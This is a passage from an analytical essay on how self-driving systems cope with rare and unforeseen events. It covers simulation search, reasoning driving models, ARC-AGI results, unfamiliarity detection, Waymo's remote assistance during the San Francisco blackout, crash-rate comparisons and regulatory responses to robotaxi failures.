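One objection to all of these methods is that developers can simulate only events that they can already imagine or that their models can already generate. For example, engineers can simulate Koopman's leash only because he has described it.

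Part of the answer is that a search can find failures that nobody wrote down. No one scripted the crashes in Feng and colleagues' simulator. In one of them, three vehicles boxed in the test car from different sides. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, did something similar with pictures. They used a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They kept a photographed car unchanged, had the model redraw everything around it, and adjusted the noise ε in the direction that increased an object detector's error L:

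new ε = ε + α · ∂L/∂ε

This is gradient descent in reverse, applied to a picture instead of a network's weights, with step size α. In some of the resulting scenes, the detector missed the car, classified it as a truck or reported an aeroplane that wasn't there. But only 6.58 percent of the images caused a failure, which would be 5 of the 76 car images analysed. People still chose the themes, such as fog, glare, snow and dust storms, by writing them into the prompts.

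A search can also find only events that its simulator can represent. Feng and colleagues' simulator contains only vehicles and roads, so it can't produce a dog. The weighted crash rate likewise leaves out any event that is missing from the model of real traffic.

World models trained on general video can represent far more than this, including things their engineers have never thought about, but they also have to get the consequences right. Asked for a dog on a long leash, a model could generate a convincing picture but then show the simulated car driving between the dog and its owner with nothing happening, because few videos show a car catching a leash. Training on that scene would teach the network that the gap is safe.

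The animal test counts against another of the objection's assumptions, that developers must imagine each event separately. The network started braking for a camel without needing one in the new training data, because it had already learned from examples of pedestrians and cars what to do when its path was blocked.

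## Handling a new situation at run time

A car may not need to have encountered an event before if it can work out what to do when the event happens. If it can't, it may still detect that something is wrong, stop safely and request human help. Koopman did some of each when he slowed down for the dog and then worked out that there was a leash.

### A model that reasons before it steers

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* that the main obstacle to full self-driving is shifting from perceiving the road to reasoning about it. In one of their examples, a ball rolls into the street and the car slows down because a child may be following it. A network that maps images directly to speeds would have to learn this from recordings of balls and children, whereas a language model can learn it from the large amount of text people have written about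 them.

Yu and colleagues doubt that hand-written rules could do the same job, because driving on open roads keeps requiring more rules and exceptions. Earlier hybrids of networks and explicit symbols, the kind of redesign that Marcus and Dickson favour, often needed people to connect the two parts by hand. Yu and colleagues regard language models as a more practical way to reason, though they still want future hybrids that engineers can verify.

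*UniUGP* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a driving model of this kind. Its core is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text together and produces text. The system works in four steps:

1. It takes in several camera frames and an instruction in words, and converts both into lists of numbers that the network can process together.
2. It describes the scene and reasons about it in text, one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so "the dog is leaning back" can lead to "something is holding it" and then to "the gap may not be clear".
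3. Another part of the network, which shares information with the language part, produces the car's path. It starts with random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a sensible path.
4. A video generator shows what should happen if the car follows that path. Engineers can switch it off to save computing power.

To train the planning part, the researchers mix a recorded path with random noise:

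mixture = λ · path + (1 − λ) · noise

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the path. Suppose the car was 8 metres ahead after one second and the noise value is 2 metres. With λ at ½, the mixture is 5 metres and the correct direction is +6.

Written reasoning lets the car use knowledge that isn't in any driving data, but it can't make up for a detail missing from the network's image features. If those features don't capture the dog's posture, the model has no basis for inferring a leash.

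The path also doesn't have to follow from the text, because a different part of the network produces it. In *ReactBench-AD*, the Alpamayo models planned too little braking even when their own text called for it, though they still did better than the other models. AutoVLA hardly reacted at all, although *UniUGP* reports that it can also write out its reasoning. So a model that can reason in text won't necessarily brake.

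The way researchers produce training examples of reasoning may add to the problem. For *UniUGP*, they gave an existing vision-language model the path the car later took, had it write reasoning that justified that path, and corrected the results by hand. At run time, the trained model has to reason its way to a path without being given one.

ByteDance tested the model's planning on 4,021 recorded driving segments that Waymo chose to capture events making up less than 0.003 percent of daily driving. The model predicts the car's path for the next five seconds, and *UniUGP* claims better generalisation to such situations than earlier methods. However, the car never drives the predicted path in this test, and in *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal and colleagues found that the model that best matched recorded paths was not the one that drove best.

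### When less than a second remains

Reasoning takes time, and Yu and colleagues call the conflict between slow deliberation and the split-second demands of vehicle control unresolved. If a car at speed v is τ seconds from an obstacle and spends δ seconds thinking before it brakes, the deceleration it needs to stop in time rises from v/2τ to:

a = v / 2(τ − δ)

If an obstacle is one second away and a car brakes at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 20 km/h can spend up to 0.65 seconds computing a response and still stop before the obstacle. The limit falls to 0.38 seconds at 36 km/h and 0.13 seconds at 50 km/h. At 58 km/h, the car has to brake immediately.

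Suppose a model driving a car at 50 km/h writes 100 tokens a second. It would have time for 13 tokens, roughly enough for "A child may be following the ball, so brake," but not enough to work out whether swerving was safer. A fast network that reacts without writing anything has to handle this kind of emergency, and it can use only what it learned beforehand.

Reasoning is more useful if it starts before the emergency. The ball appears before the child does, so a car that slows down for the ball may never have to brake hard. Slowing down also gives it more time to reason, since an obstacle 30 metres away is three seconds away at 36 km/h but six at 18 km/h. The car still needs something to prompt this caution, as Koopman's sense of risk did.

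On Brooks's closed-off street, a car could have waited at the kerb for a minute while a slow model worked out that driving the wrong way was acceptable. Reasoning is much better suited to situations like this, where the car can wait, than to a child running into the road.

### How Chollet's view changed

Chollet originally objected that deep learning generalises only to inputs close to its training examples. He created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test whether a system could generalise further. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that answered without lengthy reasoning, scored 5 percent.

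In an August 2024 talk, Chollet still argued that making language models larger would not lead to general intelligence. A few months later, OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored about 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in a cheaper setting and 87 percent in a more expensive one.

Chollet had thought of a language model as a store of millions of small programs. He thought a prompt retrieves one program and the model runs it, but the model can't combine several into a new program for a new task. He concluded that o3, a system built on a language model, could do this and so adapt to something new. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, though OpenAI had not explained how it worked. He had long recommended combining networks with a search for programs, so o3 did not change his view of networks that answer without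 searching.

He had two reservations about o3. It reasoned in sentences, which can't be run and tested like code, so another model probably had to judge each step, and that judgement might be wrong in unfamiliar situations. It also depended on examples of reasoning that people had prepared. Both reservations apply to driving models like *UniUGP*, which reason in sentences and learn from examples that people have corrected.

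Newer models solved harder puzzles. At least two members of the public had solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the next set, but o3 on its cheaper setting scored only about 4 percent in early tests. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games. Players have to work out the rules, the controls and even the goal by making moves and watching what happens. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, but the best model scored 0.37 percent at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, revised its figures in April, putting the best score at 0.50 percent.

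Those scores make the models look slightly worse than they were, because the score for each level depends on how many moves the player uses:

score = (human moves / model's moves)²

A model that completes a level in 100 moves scores only 1 percent if a person takes 10. Using fewer moves than the person earns no extra credit, and thinking time doesn't affect the score.

To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves, and determines how much of its earlier reasoning it can still use. ARC Prize reports results for two harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The provider adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories.

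| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the March 2026 release, as revised | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and both were records in September 2026. Both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The rise between the Sol figures is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI claims only a tripling in the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

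A model's score can also reflect the work of the people who built its harness. With a harness handmade for a game its designers knew, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general features that a company offers to all its customers if reports state the settings and the cost.

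The human baseline for scoring may have changed between March and September. The Decoder reported at the launch that scores were based on the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's September page uses the median player who finished each level. If the median player needed twice as many moves, the change could at most quadruple a score. That would raise 0.5 percent to 2 percent, so the change can't explain a rise to 62.7 percent.

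With the provider adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even if they learned to finish the games. Astra still scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none", so it apparently didn't need long deliberation before every move as long as it kept what it had already worked out.

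ARC Prize examined how Astra did this and found that it wrote itself compact notes about where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This partly answers Chollet's worry about reasoning that is never tested against reality.

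Astra's weights did not change while it played. It learned each game by gathering observations and applying general methods for finding rules, which it had acquired in training. In these games, a learned way of investigating governed its response to novelty, contrary to the critics' claim in their third step that nothing a network has learned governs its response to novelty of this kind.

It is less certain how new the games were to the models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and The Decoder notes that the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the test games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a Witness game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar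 way. Astra came out later than Opus 5, so OpenAI also had time to prepare a model for this type of game.

The most important difference for driving is that the games don't advance until the player moves, so a model can think for a minute about its next move. The player can also learn by trial and error, which is unsafe for a car. For example, driving between a dog and its owner to see what happens could cause an accident.

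ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The same move always has the same effect in the games, whereas sounding a horn at a delivery truck can have different effects. The results are strong evidence that systems built on neural networks can work out unfamiliar rules when they have time and room for mistakes, but they provide very little evidence about how such systems would handle a hazard that appears a second before impact.

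### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

A car that can't interpret a scene may still detect that the scene is unfamiliar. The simplest method is to raise an alarm when the network's confidence falls below a threshold. This works only if confidence falls for unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found that it often does, though Koopman's worry about overconfidence still applies.

Another method is to train several networks and look for disagreement. In the earlier model of a car, the right speed is x₁ − 5x₂, where x₂ is 1 when there is a cable across the road. Suppose three copies of the model train on data without cables. Each learns the correct weight for x₁, but the weights for x₂ stay at their random starting values, say 0.2, −0.9 and 0.7. On a clear road with x₁ = 3, all three output 3. When a cable appears, they output 3.2, 2.1 and 3.7. All three are badly wrong, but their disagreement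 shows that training never determined how they should respond to a cable.

This alarm is easy to disable by accident. The common penalty that shrinks unused weights reduces all three weights for x₂ to zero. The three copies then output 3 whether or not there is a cable, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

Engineers can also store the inner features of many training scenes and measure how far a new scene is from the nearest one. In the two-variable model, a scene with a cable is at least 1 unit from every training example, which is easy to detect if the other scenes are close together. But suppose there are 512 features, and each typically differs by 0.1 between a normal scene and its nearest neighbour. The normal distance is then about 2.3 units, and adding a cable raises it only to about 2.5, an increase that ordinary variation between scenes could easily hide.

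Fang and colleagues proved that no detection method works for every kind of unfamiliar input. Any method also needs someone to choose a threshold for rejecting an input. In laboratory tests, researchers commonly set it so that the detector accepts 95 percent of ordinary inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. A car that ran such a detector once a second would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. To reduce that to one in ten hours of driving, the detector could reject only one ordinary scene in 36,000. Changing the threshold to achieve this would also make the detector miss more unfamiliar scenes, so a good laboratory score doesn't show that a detector is good enough for a car.

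### Stopping and asking for help

After an alarm, the car has to respond safely, for example by slowing down, pulling over or stopping where it is. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, but it requires finding a clear space and steering into it, and the network doing this may be the same one that just failed to interpret the scene.

The company can then provide remote assistance. At Waymo, the car sometimes has a plan and requests confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go ahead, so the agent does not have to take over the driving. A small staff can support a large fleet because each car needs help only occasionally.

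An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that American regulators should test these procedures along with the driving. It points out that a car can be safer than a human driver overall and still get in the way of an ambulance. Under its proposal, manufacturers would have to show what a car does as its confidence drops, show how an authorised person can override it, and define what a remote helper may do.

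### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had foreseen the situation each individual car faced and had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

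The cars sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and says they had worked during smaller outages. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how the checks failed in a larger one. The company detected dark signals as early as noon, and for the first few hours its cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

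A company can run remote assistance with few agents because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes an agent one minute. That makes about 13 requests a minute, which 20 agents can handle comfortably.

Now suppose a blackout makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so the queue grows until the average wait is about half an hour and about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. Doubling the number of agents would leave half the fleet stopped. The actual staffing is unknown because Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators the company has for each car.

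Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says not all of these happened at dark signals, and the count may include cars stuck in traffic or behind other stationary vehicles. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's account, since 63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593.

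The two accounts of the effect on emergency services are harder to reconcile. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The SFCTA lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

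The help line for emergency crews was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Fire crews stuck behind a stalled robotaxi therefore depended on a company that was already struggling to respond to requests from its own cars.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. His criticism of the delay is fair, but the cars' caution also contributed to the problem. Waiting for confirmation is safe for one car at one junction, but hundreds of cars waiting at the same time can block streets that other cars and fire engines need.

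Human drivers also made traffic worse at the same dark signals, but each decided when to cross without waiting for a small group of people to approve. Robotaxis running the same software tend to hesitate at the same things, so a surprise that affects a whole city can quickly overwhelm the people they all rely on for approval. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. An agent who handles each car separately may not be able to clear such a jam, because one car has to move before the next one can.

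Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they ask for help less often. Both fixes address only dark signals. An alert based on the total number of requests, whatever their cause, would cover more kinds of unforeseen events and could prompt the company to start parking cars before the queue grew too long. It would be less useful in an earthquake that also brought down the mobile network, because many of the requests would never arrive.

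## The record of driverless cars

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough without anyone at the wheel for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. If neural networks are unreliable on open roads, that should raise the crash rate. The rate doesn't capture every failure, though, since an event like the San Francisco blackout can strand hundreds of cars without causing a crash.

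### Crash rates

Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published this independent comparison in July 2026.

The hard part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers was deciding what counts as a crash. American rules required companies to report almost any contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. But people report far less, and around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So Teoh and colleagues read the companies' description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable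 person would have reported it.

The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering 977 separate incidents. They dropped about a quarter of the incidents, mostly because they happened off public roads, a person was driving or there was no real crash. They judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of those 159, and 64 of the 89 happened with no driver in the car.

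Those cars drove about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both figures leave out freeways. The reduction is:

1 − 1.28 / 4.06 ≈ 0.68

With only 64 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 75 percent. The researchers judged that the Waymo was probably not the main contributor to 54 of the crashes.

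The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers counted. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. But Teoh and colleagues counted 64, and they would have had to count about 203, more than three times as many, to make the two rates equal. They also counted every "maybe" case against Waymo, and these made up 39 of the 64.

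Waymo publishes its own comparison, which focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags because companies must report all of them. Waymo (2026) claimed 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles. On Waymo's safety page, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and the reduction was 95 percent.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
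|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Any injury (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Any injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Because of chance, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

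Estimates of the human injury crash rate vary a lot with the method. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and the same adjustment would raise Teoh and colleagues' estimate to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas have more crashes. Against a baseline of 1.87, Waymo's rate of 0.67 in the city would still be 64 percent lower, compared with the 90 percent reduction that Waymo claims.

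Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among driverless cars, while human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal involvements, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure of about one death per 100 million miles, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. At the human rate in those areas, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 1.1 fatal involvements in their 50 million miles. The probability of none would be e^(−1.1), or about a third, so the absence of deaths in that period is very weak evidence that the cars are less prone to fatal crashes than human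 drivers.

At the same rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six. Waymo doesn't list deaths separately but includes them among its roughly three serious crashes. If all three were fatal, average drivers would do as well or better over that distance about 15 percent of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

### Zoox and Tesla

Other companies can't be compared in this way because they publish few mileage figures or none. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 10 crashes in the IIHS data that a human driver might have reported, and some of those cars may have had a safety driver on board. Without knowing how many miles Zoox's cars drove, nobody outside the company can tell whether 10 crashes is high or low for that distance.

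Even less is known about Tesla. PrimeVitas AI (2026), a private firm, wrote in a comment to the American road-safety regulator that a California official had confirmed in March that Tesla's service there was not autonomous. By this account, the service runs on a limousine permit, its system needs a human driver's supervision, and Tesla doesn't have to report safety data on it. If so, its crash record would reflect how a person and a network perform together. The evidence from crash statistics about driverless cars therefore all comes from one company.

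### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo drove around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

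The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. According to School Bus Fleet, five of them happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again before the lights went off or the stop arm folded in. So the cars had usually responded to the bus at first, but the software then failed to determine when it was safe to go.

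By then, every car had the new software, but the violations continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began looking into incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In the autumn, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer school holidays.

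According to Education Week (2026), Waymo's safety chief told a local station in January that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means at least 2,000 a week, the cars would have had more than 30,000 encounters in the four months to early December. The 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta would then amount to fewer than one per thousand encounters, though nobody knows how many others went unrecorded. A failure this infrequent is easy to miss in testing, even when the situation is ordinary.

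### Floods, roadworks and fireworks

Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, describes several failures from spring 2026. In late April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded road. Its software had registered that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a technical fix.

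Waymo's cars also drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks. The first case was in Phoenix in early April, when a car drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but in May its cars entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company expanded a recall to more than 3,000 vehicles. The published crash rates cover only surface streets, so these incidents don't affect them.

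On 4 July, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove into an intersection where people were setting off illegal fireworks and ran over one of them. ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*, a blog post about the incident, adds that other Waymos ran out of charge in traffic that weekend and had to be towed. It also cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases in which emergency workers had to move a Waymo, once while responding to a mass shooting.

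### "Not rare or extreme"

Four days later, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars to report a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

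He gave the companies until the end of July to present solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or jailed, but that it is unclear how NHTSA would punish a company. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that Morrison later told Reuters the agency would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued.

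Later legislation would require companies to run emergency hotlines, keep cars out of areas that officials mark off, and meet enforceable performance standards. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) also describes a package that NHTSA announced on 30 July, which includes a three-year project to develop a national performance standard and a review of federal guidance on encounters with emergency crews. While demanding better behaviour, NHTSA also used the package to loosen some limits, allowing Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

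The problem continued in September. On the 14th, an empty Waymo blocked an Austin fire engine that had its lights flashing and was trying to turn into a hotel driveway, and a person had to intervene, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026).

### Which failures were unforeseen

Morrison's objection also matters to the critics' argument about rare and unforeseen events, because most of these failures were not rare or unforeseen. The table adds the blackout and a 2023 crash that Teoh and colleagues mention. In that crash, a car from Waymo's former rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

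| Failure | How common the situation is | Had anyone foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Common | Yes, traffic law covers it |
| Entering closed construction zones | Common | Yes, signs and cones mark them |
| Obstructing emergency crews | Common for a fleet in a large city | Yes |
| Not responding to smoke or fire | Rare for one driver, regular for a fleet | Yes |
| Driving into a flood | Rare | Yes, the software registered deep water |
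| Driving over a lit firework | Rare outside a few nights a year | The kind of event, yes; this scene, perhaps not |
| Stalling in a citywide blackout | Rare | Dark signals, yes; the surge in requests for help, apparently not |
| Dragging a pedestrian thrown by another car | Very rare | Apparently not |

An event that is rare for one driver can happen many times across a fleet. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so an event that one driver meets once in a lifetime has come up for its cars about 300 times. The company has had many chances to learn from such events, but its cars have also had more chances to fail, so a growing list of incidents doesn't show that the cars are getting worse.

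In the school bus and flood cases, the system detected the important feature but still did the wrong thing, much like the Alpamayo models in *ReactBench-AD*. Training may never have connected the feature to the right action, which is the problem described in the critics' third step. But Waymo hasn't published enough about its software to show whether a network, a hand-written rule or the connection between them was at fault.

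The list can't show how the cars handle truly unforeseen events. Most such events probably end without a crash, a citation or a video, whether the car responded correctly or was lucky. A car that passed Koopman's dog safely only because the owner pulled the dog back would not appear in these records.

### Why each nine takes as much work as the last

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving from 2017 to 2022, attributed the slow progress to a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached the first nine, 99 percent is the second, and 99.9 percent is the third. He said each nine takes about the same amount of work, and estimated that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. He had taken a flawless ride in an early Waymo around 2014.

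If each nine costs the same amount of work c, the total work needed to bring the failure rate down to q is:

work = c · log₁₀(1/q)

Raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent removes nine failures in every hundred attempts. The same amount of work then removes nine in every thousand, and after that nine in every ten thousand, so progress seems to slow down even though the failure rate keeps falling tenfold. Each tenfold reduction is called a "nine". Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 1.3 nines better than the human average, or roughly one-twentieth of it.

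Karpathy offered this as a rule of thumb from experience, and whether it holds depends on the tail of the distribution of hazards. Suppose engineers fix hazards one at a time, starting with the most frequent. If each type is 1 percent rarer than the one before, every 229 fixes cut the remaining failures by a factor of ten, so each nine takes the same number of fixes, as Karpathy describes. With a heavier tail, in which the k-th type is k² times rarer than the first (so the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer), about 6 fixes cut failures to a tenth of their original level, about 60 to a hundredth, and about 600 to a thousandth, so each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the last.

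His rule is therefore more hopeful than the heavy-tail argument. With a heavy tail, it can hold only if each round of work is about ten times as productive as the last, for instance because one fix covers many related hazards. Engineers must also find those hazards, and encountering events that are ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving. Waymo's driverless mileage has grown quickly enough to help, from 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 to more than 270 million in total.

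### What an average can hide

Crash rates cover every hazard the cars meet, including those no engineer has thought of. With about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the true rate is unlikely to be higher than one in 31 million miles. That limit also applies to serious crashes from unforeseen events, at least in these cities and with the current arrangements. A limit on the combined probability of failure is the kind of evidence that He and colleagues want.

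But the same figures don't rule out that the cars are much worse than people at handling strange events. Suppose such events cause 1 percent of human drivers' serious crashes, or about 0.6 of the 58 that average drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars were ten times as bad in those situations and perfect in all others, they would have had about six serious crashes on average, and three or fewer about one time in six.

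Passengers might reasonably accept that trade, since they would be much safer overall. It is harder to accept if many cars fail at once. Using an average means treating each mile as a separate trial, but an earthquake or a blackout can affect every car in a city on the same evening. If the fleet has never been through such an event, years of good figures can't show what will happen.

Public confidence also depends on how the cars handle rare events. Teoh and colleagues say the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

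### How people do in the same situations

There is little data for comparing driverless cars with human drivers facing the same school bus or flooded road. A school district may know how many drivers it has caught passing its buses but not how many stopped. In one of the January incidents that Head Topics describes, other drivers had also failed to stop for the bus. People also made traffic worse in the San Francisco blackout. These single cases show only that human drivers are well short of perfect.

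Waymo has tried to get around the problem with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people. But the test includes only situations in which a human driver failed. It leaves out those that people handle well, such as Koopman stopping for the dog, so it can't show whether the software would fail in them.

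The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The averages include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues accept that this measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could. A driverless car can beat that average by never being drunk or distracted, even if it is no better than an alert person at making sense of a strange scene. Waymo compares its software with an alert, unimpaired driver in simulations, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

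The comparison can be awkward because a very fast reaction could make up for a lack of caution, and crash statistics can't separate the two. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she climbed out of a stopped car. She had minor injuries. The Waymo had been going about 17 mph before braking, and Waymo claimed that the braking had significantly reduced the speed of impact, which it presented as a benefit of its technology. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school at drop-off time.

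### Who deserves the credit

The cars in these statistics rely on more than neural networks. Quartz (2026) reports that they travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow. The crash comparison is still fair because the human baseline comes from the same cities. But the critics' argument is about driving without such limits, and Waymo can choose where its cars drive. After the San Antonio flood, for example, Waymo protected its cars by taking roads off the map before any network had learned anything new about water.

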